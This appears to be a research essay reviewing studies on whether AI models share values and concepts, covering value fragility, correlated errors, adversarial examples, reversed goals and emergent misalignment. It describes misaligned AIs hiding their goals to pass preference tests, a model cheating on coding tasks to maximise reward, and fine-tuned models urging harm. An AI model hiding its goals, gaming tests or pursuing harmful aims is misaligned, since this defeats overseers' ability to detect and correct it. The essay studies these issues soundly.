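Some outcomes did affect the models' work. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no promised outcome, even after the researchers removed refusals. The researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained the models to reject them. So deliberately trained values may influence behaviour more than the preferences ranked in a test.

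Other evidence suggests that measured preferences predict some decisions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but did not consistently affect how well the models performed tasks.

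A model's measured preferences therefore seem to predict what it will recommend or pick when asked to choose, but there is little evidence that it works towards those outcomes at other times. If two models' preferences have a correlation of 0.8, the models might give similar advice, but it would still be unclear whether they would pursue similar goals.

### The same model in different settings

Two models can agree in one setting and disagree in another, because a model's preferences change with its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five settings: answering a plain question, or writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The setting changed the models' choices far more than rewording the question did.

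The broad order of the models' preferences stayed much the same across settings, but finer details changed. One such detail was how many lives in one region a model treated as worth one life in another. These exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median, so a rate of 2 to 1 in one setting might become about 5 to 1 in another.

All five models became more favourable to countries in the Global South when writing video scripts, and more favourable to the Global North when answering a plain question. Two models, or even two copies of the same model, may therefore agree when doing the same job but disagree when one writes scripts and the other answers questions.

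But their overall leanings were not all alike. On subjective questions, such as which country has better "vibes", models from Mistral (France), Alibaba (China) and Anthropic (US) all favoured the Global South on average. An earlier study that Trhlik and colleagues discuss found that an OpenAI model favoured the Global North.

Measured preferences also depend on the form of the answer. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, choose between them in pairs, and write their own. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but in pairwise comparisons it preferred a different one every time. Its own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

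Ratings reliably predicted choices in ten of the 17 model setups with enough usable answers. The researchers also ranked the ten Schwartz values by how strongly each model expressed them in each kind of answer. The median correlation between a model's rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but 0.43 for ratings and free answers. A model's results on one kind of test can therefore be closer to other models' results on that test than to its own results on another, though differences between the studies make exact comparisons unreliable.

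*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with judgments about money. The researchers described a traveller's or renter's preferences to six models and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another. The person should then find the two flights equally attractive when the second is $100 cheaper. If the model keeps putting that difference at $40, no single utility function fits both answers. The researchers found large inconsistencies that remained when they averaged many answers. But the models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own.

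### Pretraining, post-training or copying?

Researchers have explained similar results differently. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' preferences converge mainly because their pretraining data overlap. They reason that if models come to describe the world similarly as they grow, they may come to evaluate it similarly too. Huang and colleagues instead credit the training that developers use to align models with human values, but neither study isolates the cause.

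Researchers can separate these explanations by testing *base models*, which have had pretraining but not post-training. If pretraining is the main cause, base models from different developers should already have similar preferences. If post-training is the main cause, the similarity should appear or grow when developers turn the base models into assistants.

Zhang and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training shifted each model's values and made its answers more consistent, but the direction of the shift depended on the model family. Qwen models moved almost directly towards the human average, while earlier Llama models moved in quite a different direction. Models can therefore each become more consistent without agreeing more with one another.

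Chetvergov and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found no statistically reliable difference in the outcomes they tested. But many of the base models' answers were unusable because they didn't follow the required format, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Base models are hard to test because post-training has not yet settled which character they portray. The average of a base model's answers may only reflect what sort of people usually appear in texts like the test prompts.

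Post-training may contribute to the agreement, because developers reward similar behaviour, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Wang and colleagues also cite research arguing that current methods reward consensus and penalise variety. Several of the shared preferences match developers' aims. The models in Wang and colleagues' study preferred questions on which they could be very helpful and avoided obscene or risky ones. Their dislike of tedious work is harder to explain this way, since developers want models to do it well. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they couldn't say whether this dislike came from pretraining.

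Training one model on another's outputs could make their preferences agree even if their developers had different aims. This might help explain why American and Chinese models agree so closely on Huang and colleagues' test, but similar pretraining data and similar ideas about good advice might also help explain it. If copying were important, a model should resemble the model it learned from more than it resembles other models of similar ability, including in its odd preferences. None of these studies checked for that.

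A more direct experiment would take two base models and apply two companies' post-training to each separately, producing four models. Whether models agreed more when they shared a base or when they shared post-training would show which stage was the main cause of agreement. Repeating the experiment with and without another model's outputs in the training data would show how much copying adds.

Models from different developers often share a general tendency but differ in its strength. On a questionnaire about values, Gemini-2.5-Pro had an average correlation of only 0.70 with the other models that Huang and colleagues tested, while the correlation between any two of the others was above 0.85. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which all the models avoided financial risk, but to very different degrees. This pattern could arise if pretraining or common aims produce the shared tendency and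 each company's methods determine its strength, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

### Agreement among models that developers chose to release

Developers trained all the finished assistants in these studies to behave acceptably. They also test their models before release and try to correct objectionable preferences. Agreement among the resulting models may only show that developers want similar behaviour and have some success in producing it. Misaligned goals would be the ones this process missed or created by accident.

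Preferences that developers did not intend are therefore more informative, but the evidence on whether models share them is mixed. The models in Wang and colleagues' study shared a dislike of tedious work and a tendency to avoid unwelcome truths, while those in Trhlik and colleagues' study differed in which parts of the world they favoured. None of these preferences is clearly a goal that a model would pursue against its developers' wishes.

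A model with such a goal might also hide it. If two misaligned AIs knew which answers people wanted, they could both give those answers and agree on all 500 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes while pursuing entirely different goals.

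## Do small differences between shared concepts matter when AIs are powerful?

Two AIs could agree on nearly every test question and still want very different futures, because the tests mostly cover familiar things such as pets, money and careers. A powerful AI could bring about far stranger outcomes, and it would look for the one that best suited its goal. If its concept of happiness differed slightly from another AI's, the best future by its standard might be worth almost nothing by the other's.

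### The value fragility argument

Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile. Carlsmith quotes his claim that losing any one of several dimensions of value would make the future worthless. An AI that valued everything people value except variety might replay a single perfect experience for ever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into a pleasant simulation. One that didn't care about consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

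In its general form, *value fragility* is the claim that if two agents' values differ even slightly, a future that one of them has optimised to the limit will be worth little to the other. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith also quotes, compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger between those stations can take any of them, but the lines end as far apart as Richmond and Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to the limit, though, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with blissful drugged rats, and religious morality might mean singing hymns for ever in giant jewelled cubes.

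The argument applies to two AIs as much as to an AI and a person. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, each of whom might regard a universe full of another's version as little better than one full of paperclips. Similarly, two AIs that both wanted as much happiness as possible could agree on every ordinary question, yet each gain little if the other succeeded.

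### Divergence on reflection

Value fragility concerns the futures that agents would create once they had settled on their values. It could be true or false regardless of whether slightly different minds will reach different values as they think their values through. For example, nearly all minds might settle on one of two moral theories whose ideal futures have nothing in common. Or every mind might settle on a slightly different theory but be quite happy with the others' ideal futures.

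Yudkowsky expects divergence because failed predictions can expose a false belief, but an agent can pursue an unusual goal successfully, so nothing corrects it. Soares adds that if an AI has a messy mix of drives, its eventual goals will depend on how it resolves the conflicts between them. Carlsmith points out that much of this is true of people too. He thinks the hope that most people would converge on similar values after enough reflection rests on a strong empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

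Shared training data would not prevent this kind of divergence, since human text leaves many moral conflicts unsettled. When keeping a promise would mean not relieving someone's suffering, one AI might favour keeping the promise and another might favour relieving the suffering. If value fragility is also true, that one difference could lead the two AIs to disagree almost completely about what the future should be like.

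### Dividing one unit of resources

A simple example shows when a small difference in values matters. An AI has one unit of resources to divide between two goods, art (x) and science (y). AI A values the result at 0.51x + 0.49y, and AI B values it at 0.49x + 0.51y. The cosine of the angle between their weights is

(0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51) / (0.51² + 0.49²) ≈ 0.9992

so their values are almost identical. Yet A does best by putting everything into art, and B by putting everything into science. Across the possible divisions their preferences have a correlation of −1, because every bit of resources moved from science to art helps A and hurts B.

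But very little is at stake. If A decides, B gets 0.49 out of a possible 0.51. That is 96% of its best result, counting a world with neither good as zero.

Now suppose B values x × y instead, so art and science are each worthless to it without the other. In ordinary circumstances A and B still agree. If the amounts of art and science vary independently between 0.4 and 0.6, A's and B's scores have a correlation above 0.99. But when A is free to choose, it puts everything into art, and B's score is 1 × 0 = 0.

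Diminishing returns are an intermediate case. The square roots in the table make the first bit of art or science worth more than the last.

| A's values | A's choice | B's values | B's share of its best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51x + 0.49y | all art | 0.49x + 0.51y | 96% |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | all art | 0.49√x + 0.51√y | 69% |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | all art | x × y | 0% |
| 0.51√x + 0.49√y | 52% art, 48% science | 0.49√x + 0.51√y | 99.9% |
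| 0.51√x + 0.49√y | 52% art, 48% science | x × y | 99.8% |

The damage therefore depends on how each AI values combinations of the two goods, as well as on how similar the AIs' values are. B loses everything only if it needs a mixture and A has no reason to provide one. If A also prefers a mixture, B does very well even when its utility is the product of the two goods.

Yudkowsky's examples resemble the product x × y with one ingredient missing. Suppose a good life has ten ingredients, and an AI divides its resources equally among nine of them because it doesn't care about the tenth. If people value the sum of the ten, with equal weights and the diminishing returns in the table, they get about 95% of their best result. If they value the product, they get nothing. Human values probably include both patterns. A world without music could still be good, but it is hard to see what would be good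 about a world without consciousness.

### Does strong optimisation always break agreement?

*Extremal Goodhart* is the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith has found. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone relies on it to control things. Two utility functions may be correlated over a limited range of outcomes but not over the much larger range that a powerful AI could search. If the correlation disappears there, the best outcome by one function will on average be no better than a random outcome by the other. Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

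Two AIs with similar goals can still benefit from each other's choices when they search through many more outcomes. Suppose their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, and the first AI picks its favourite from a million outcomes. That outcome will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average for the first AI and, on average, about 4.4 above for the second. The second AI's own favourite would be about 4.9 above, so it still gets roughly 90% of the possible gain. It loses more only if the correlation is weaker among extreme outcomes than among ordinary ones, as in the example where A chooses all art and B multiplies.

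Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are a particular kind of small difference, one that removes a value completely. An AI that cared about variety slightly less than people do might still create plenty of it.

Carlsmith worries that the argument proves too much, because it sets no lower limit on how different two agents must be and so seems to apply between people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experiences, which by Yudkowsky's standard would destroy nearly all value. Yet Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, if they had the power to shape the future, would create one far better than paperclips. If that is right, AIs with human-like goals might also tolerate each other's ideal futures. But nobody has been able to check this, because no person has ever had that much power, which is partly why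 people live together peacefully.

Some goals also don't push an AI toward extremes. If an AI gets nearly everything it wants from a small share of the available resources, it has little reason to fight over the rest. An AI whose goal is never to lie may have a slightly odd concept of lying, but it wouldn't need to reshape the world to avoid lying.

### Image classifiers under attack

An image classifier trained on labelled photos learns concepts close enough to people's that it labels most new photos as they would. But an attacker can make it label a dog as a car by altering the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that such *adversarial examples* exist because the classifier has learned a function that differs subtly from the one in people's heads. The two functions agree in most cases in ordinary tests,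 but an attacker searches for the cases where they don't.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make image classifiers work more like human vision. Because people see objects at many distances and through constantly moving eyes, the researchers gave their classifier several versions of each photo at once, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise and small shifts. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. When they altered images to fool the new classifier, the changes tended to make sense to people. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, according to which more similar learners should form more similar concepts.

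They also reported that the classifier resisted attacks well, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that it was much weaker than it seemed. Its randomness and its way of combining layers had made it hard for standard attacks to find changes that would fool it. They designed changes to fool a simpler version of the classifier, averaging out the randomness, and then used them on the full version. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on photos in ten categories, and from 48% to 14% on photos in 100 categories. Concepts can therefore look more human when someone inspects them and still fail to match human ones under attack.

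An AI that searched for the outcome that scored highest on its own concept of fairness might find one that people consider grossly unfair. This would be a little like an attacker finding an image that a classifier mislabels. Agreement with people on thousands of everyday dilemmas would do little to rule this out, for the same reason that accuracy on ordinary photos doesn't rule out adversarial examples.

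But the comparison with altered images has limits. Even a 32 × 32 pixel photo contains 3,072 numbers that an attacker can adjust independently, whereas an AI has to act through the physical world and can't adjust every detail of a society separately. An AI that considered only a few sensible plans might never come across the strange cases. Images also have a clear standard, because people still see a dog in the altered photo. People often disagree about how moral concepts apply to unfamiliar cases, so there may be no single human judgement to compare with the AI's.

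Adversarial examples also suggest that separately trained systems can differ from people in the same way. According to Fort and Lakshminarayanan, an image designed to fool one classifier fools others surprisingly often, even ones with a different architecture, but doesn't fool people to a comparable extent.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

For language models, much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Two models that both choose the right answer may both know it, so researchers look at questions both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second comparison, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures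 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Smaller studies from 2026 also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku chose the same wrong option in 10 of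 the 15 cases where both were wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models differed in how accurately they described the world's writing systems but erred in the same direction on the same features.

However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 80% of models that get a question wrong choose one plausible option, and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% Kim and colleagues found.

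Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both of Kim and colleagues' sets of multiple-choice answers, allowing for how hard each question was and how tempting each option was. The unexplained agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so their method can miss similarities shared by all the models being compared. If every model shares a misconception, for example, the questions it affects will just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these didn't seem unusually alike, but they did once other companies' models were added.

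*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. After accounting for this, agreement on wrong answers was about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns in their ordinary writing and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Part of this agreement may still be due to hard questions, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate. A modest amount of shared error seems the most plausible reading.

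### Shared with each other, or shared with people?

If every model chooses the same tempting wrong answer, the models share a deviation from human concepts only if people don't tend to choose it too. If people do, the models may have learned a human mistake. Comparing the models' answers with an answer key can't distinguish these cases, so how the models differ from human judgements matters more.

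Kim and colleagues made one such comparison, in which twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This is one of the few results that concern an evaluation rather than a fact. But an odd human rating makes both models seem to deviate in the same direction. If the human ratings and each model's ratings contained equal amounts of independent noise, the noise in the human ratings alone would produce a correlation of 0.5.

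The same problem is worse in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models function as a single oracle with some noise. But the high correlations don't show that the models share a distinctive bias, because each outcome pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. If two forecasters knew nothing and independently guessed 50%, give or take 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86.

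Spiro also compared the models' average errors in five subject areas with those of human forecasters. For questions from before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87, which would fit the idea that the models inherited human biases. But this is weak evidence because there were only five areas, and the correlation for later questions was −0.28.

### One deviation or many near misses

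Whether AIs agree more with each other or with people depends on how much of their deviation from the human concept is shared. Suppose 80% of the variation in each AI's scores comes from the human concept and the other 20% is deviation. Each AI's scores then correlate with human scores at √0.8, or about 0.89. If the deviations are entirely individual, the correlation between two AIs is only 0.80, so each is closer to people than to the other AI. If three quarters of the deviation is shared, the correlation between the AIs rises to 0.95. The AIs agree more with each other than with people when more than about 47% of the deviation is shared.

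If the deviations are mostly shared, several misaligned AIs with impersonal goals might all want the same not-quite-human future. People also couldn't rely on one AI to notice what was wrong with another. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

If each AI deviates from human values mostly in its own way, its values will be close to, but different from, both people's and the other AIs'. If such small differences matter little, people and the other AIs might all do fairly well whichever AI prevailed. If they matter a lot, people would find every AI's ideal future almost worthless, and the AIs would think the same of each other's, although they might still bargain over a compromise.

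The measured values of today's models form a narrow cluster, though with large gaps within it, and the models' wrong answers seem to coincide somewhat more often than chance would explain. But factual mistakes are only indirect evidence about goals. A more capable AI will correct many of its false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but Yudkowsky argues that nothing comparable would correct its goals.

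Value fragility would also apply between the AIs. A correlation of 0.95 over familiar outcomes doesn't guarantee that two AIs would choose similar futures, any more than A's and B's agreement about ordinary amounts of art and science did. Researchers could test this on a small scale by searching for the situation that one model rates as fairest, however strange, and then asking other models and people to rate it. If the other models also rated it highly and people didn't, the models would share a deviation from human judgment that persists even in extreme cases. If only the first model rated it highly, its agreement with the others would be limited to familiar cases.

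## Can AIs that share a concept want opposite things?

Two AIs can have the same concept of human welfare and still want opposite things, if one aims to raise welfare and the other to lower it. The shared concept makes this opposition possible, because an AI can't consistently prefer outcomes with lower welfare unless something inside it tracks welfare.

An AI doesn't need the concept of welfare to do harm. A paperclip maker could kill everyone on Earth without it, as an asteroid could. But the paperclip maker wouldn't care whether people died in pain or in their sleep, and it would leave them alone if they and their resources were no use to it. An AI with a reversed goal would prefer the pain and make an effort to cause it. It would also have to recognise suffering in unfamiliar places, such as a digital mind, and a few crude rules learned from familiar cases would not be enough.

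Randomly chosen goals would almost never produce such close opposition. Suppose 20 outcomes differ in ways that matter to people, and an AI's utilities for them are drawn at random from a bell curve. The chance that those utilities would have a correlation of −0.9 or lower with people's is about one in 30 million, and close agreement is just as unlikely. But if an AI already represents welfare, putting a minus sign in front of that representation is enough to give it the opposite goal. A full description of what makes a life go well might take thousands of pages, and describing the opposite goal would take only one more instruction.

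How bad a reversed goal would be depends on how low the value it minimizes can go. In the example of dividing resources between art and science, B valued the product of the two, which can't fall below zero. An AI with the reverse of B's goal would be fully satisfied by a world with no science, so it would let A put everything into art. Human welfare can fall below zero because people can suffer, so an AI that wanted it as low as possible would prefer a world full of suffering to an empty one.

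Well-aligned AIs would have the concept of welfare too, so something in training would still have to supply the minus sign.

### Exact opposites have nothing to trade

If one AI's utility function is the negative of another's, every change that helps one harms the other by the same amount, so no outcome is better than another for both. The same is true of gambles, because a gamble's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and changing the sign of every utility changes the sign of the average.

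Two AIs with exactly opposite goals have no shared reason to avoid a war, even a destructive one. Suppose they fight over a planet, where the first would create welfare worth 100 if it won and the second would create suffering worth −100. If each is equally likely to win, the expected welfare is 0. If the war ruins half the planet, the outcomes become 50 and −50, but the expected welfare is still 0, so neither AI would give up anything to prevent the damage. If the first AI has a 60% chance of winning, the expected welfare is 20 without the damage and 10 with it, so the first AI wants to prevent the damage and the second welcomes it. By contrast, a paperclip maker and a pi calculator, whose goals differ but aren't opposite, would both lose if the war ruined half the planet.

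A second goal that both AIs hold changes this. Write w for welfare and c for the survival of a library of mathematical proofs, and suppose that both AIs care about the library a tenth as much as they care about welfare:

U = w + 0.1c  V = −w + 0.1c

If w and c vary independently and by similar amounts, the correlation between U and V is −0.98, so the AIs still oppose each other on almost everything. But both benefit from any change that raises c by more than ten times as much as it raises or lowers w. If fighting would burn the library, both would rather decide who gets the planet by a coin toss that gave each the same chance of winning as the war.

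The second goal can also be about the AI itself. If each AI wants to survive, and a war would probably destroy one of them, both might prefer a coin toss that leaves the loser alive. Real AIs are unlikely to be exact opposites in every respect, so they would probably have something to trade, though it might be very little compared with what they disagree about. They would also need a way to make sure the loser kept to the agreement.

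### The reversed sign of 2019

A bug once made a language model pursue the reverse of what its trainers wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 774 million parameters (small by present standards), to continue passages from books cheerfully (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). People picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of a passage. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About 5,000 of these comparisons were enough, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

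The full training score was the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model's way of writing, which kept the text in normal English. The best a model can do with such a score is to adjust the original probabilities of the possible continuations:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, and the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful continuation with a reward of 2, a neutral one with a reward of 0, or an obscene one with a reward of −3. After training, the probabilities should be about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. If only the sign of the reward is reversed, they become 0.6%, 5% and 95%.

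A bug introduced by a change to the code had much the same effect, because it reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

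*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a question on an internet forum, cites this accident as a reason to take worse-than-death outcomes more seriously. Its writer had thought such outcomes would take a kind of negative miracle. The accident does show that a single mistake can turn a learned measure of what people like into a guide to what they dislike, and that the AI's output can still be fluent.

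However, the bug reversed a score for short pieces of text, in a system where the score was separate from the model that wrote them. The reversed score was highest for obscene text because of one line in the instructions, not because obscene text is the opposite of happy text. Reversing a goal reverses whatever training actually measured, including its mistakes and special rules. If a company's raters cared mostly about politeness, reversing their scores would produce an extremely rude AI, which might not be especially dangerous.

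### Bad code and bad advice

Since 2025, researchers have made models broadly harmful without reversing the sign of their reward. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a chatbot on code with hidden security flaws. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the model still refused to give a recipe for napalm. But when the researchers asked about AI and humans, or what to do when bored, its suggestions included enslaving humanity, taking expired medication and killing one's husband. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

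In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They trained one copy of each on the insecure code and another on similar code without the flaws. Each copy answered Betley and colleagues' eight open questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
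|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

The two Qwen models also became much less coherent, and Qwen3 did so even after training on secure code. Part of their decline may therefore come from confused answers. The result for the GPT models is clearer, because training on secure code barely changed their scores.

An average score of 42 doesn't show how often a model gives clearly harmful answers. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, counted these answers after training two smaller models on 1,000 pieces of bad medical or financial advice. Between 1.2% and 8% of the answers to the eight questions were both coherent and misaligned. A model that had fully reversed its values should give harmful answers most of the time, unless it was hiding those values.

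The harmful answers also don't look much like those of an AI that wants the opposite of human welfare. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, describes a model trained on normal recipes mixed with seafood recipes that included a poisonous ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A crook would answer that way, but an AI that wanted people to suffer would have no reason to help the user get rich.

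Evans's leading explanation, the persona view, is that the bad examples change the character the model portrays. The model has probably read about very few people who sabotage code but are otherwise kind, so a generally malicious character fits the examples better. In OpenAI's version of the experiment, a model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it should adopt a "bad boy persona". In an Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, which is a self-interested goal rather than a reversed one. Evans says nobody has a full explanation yet.

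### Is there one direction for harm?

Work by Anna Soligo and colleagues seems to support the idea of a single switch. They took copies of a model that had become misaligned after training on different data and looked for the direction in each copy's internal activity that best separated harmful answers from harmless ones. Adding activity along this direction made the answers more harmful, and removing it made them less so. The directions from different copies were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In later work, which Puri and Prakash summarise, Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to give only the kind of bad advice in its training data, but that general misalignment fits that data better for the same amount of change to the model.

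We would expect results like these if models had a single concept of harm that training could turn from something to avoid into something to pursue. But a direction that separates a villain's answers from an assistant's would behave the same way, so the results don't show that training has reversed a concept.

The results also don't show that separately trained models share the direction. Soligo and colleagues' comparison, and the later ones that test it, used copies of one original model, which still have nearly the same internal coordinates. Models from different developers don't share such coordinates, and none of the studies discussed here compared the direction across them. Training on the same insecure code made models from OpenAI and Alibaba behave badly, but the internal mechanisms might have been different.

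Even copies of one model don't always share the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more varied training data. In the model Olmo, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, close to Soligo and colleagues' results. But the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. The researchers also put the medical advice into the form of computer code and trained the model Qwen on both versions. Although the advice was the same, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.46.

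Li and colleagues then tested whether removing the direction found in one copy would undo the other copy's training. The copy of Olmo trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.3%. If both copies had reversed the same concept of harm, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

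### Harm close to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, so a model trained on bad examples should behave worst on questions that resemble them. To test this, they measured how far each question lay from the average training example in the original model's representations. They then trained the model on the bad examples and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73.

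Li and colleagues also compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models instructed to be evil. The average correlation was −0.745 for the trained models and −0.082 for the instructed ones. They conclude that the training doesn't simply give a model an evil character, since a model playing one should be about equally evil everywhere.

But the second average combines very different correlations from the four instructed models: −0.079, −0.280, −0.663 and 0.693. In Olmo, the correlation was about as strong for the instructed version (−0.663) as for the trained one (−0.645), so distance can't reliably distinguish training from role-play. Li and colleagues also chose the layer of each model that gave the best correlation and averaged the evilness scores over groups of up to 20 questions. Both choices probably make the relationship look stronger than it is for a single question.

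Still, their main result is hard to reconcile with a stable reversed value system. Someone who wanted people to suffer would want it whether the conversation was about medicine, money or gardening. The model that turned criminal only when someone mentioned the sea is even harder to reconcile with such a system. These models may have a reversed goal that becomes active only in certain contexts, as shard theory would allow. Such a goal would be much less dangerous than one that guided everything the AI did, though harder for testers to find.

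### A villain or a muddle?

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters. They had each model play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each model rated every statement ten times in each role.

After training on insecure code, the characters became cruder. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. The characters also contradicted themselves more. In 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement, GPT-4o's ten ratings differed by four points or more, compared with 2 combinations after training on secure code and none before either kind of training. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable.

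But training on secure code caused much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48% and reduced the four models' consistency by an average of 60%, compared with 75% for insecure code. Much of the effect therefore comes from narrow training of any kind.

The ratings the models gave when they weren't playing a character are more relevant to whether their values had reversed. An AI that honestly reported reversed values would rate care and fairness low, as the original models did when Costa and Vicente had them play a toxic character. Most of the models trained on insecure code kept rating care and fairness highly, along with almost everything else. A model with reversed values could also lie about valuing kindness, but these models probably weren't hiding their values, since they volunteered suggestions like enslaving humanity.

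*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) reports that strengthening a Llama model's internal features for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy made it far more exploitative but left intact its ability to work out what people were feeling. This fits the argument that an AI with an opposing goal keeps the shared concept and changes only how it uses it. However, exploiting people isn't the same as wanting them to suffer, and the researchers had to alter the model's internal features to produce the effect.

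### Reversing a reward model

A closer modern parallel to the 2019 accident comes from *reward models*, which score answers during post-training. Puri and Prakash took two reward models that strongly preferred good advice and trained them on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was always labeled "better". The pairs were either all about medicine or all about finance.

The Llama-based reward model's preference for harmful advice rose from 0% to between 86% and 97% in the seven subjects it had not trained on, such as law, careers and home safety. A second reward model, built on Qwen, changed in much the same way. Language models trained on the same pairs changed less, favouring the harmful answer in 30% to 71% of cases, compared with between 22% and 25% before training. A control version of the Llama reward model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, preferred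 harmful advice only about 10% of the time.

This looks like a reversed concept of good advice, and it appeared in two separately built models. But the reversal didn't extend to everything. On questions less like ordinary advice, the Llama version preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. On a standard safety test, it still scored 85% to 90%, down from 96%, whereas a fully reversed model would have scored close to zero. As with Li and colleagues' models, the harm was greatest on questions that resembled the training data.

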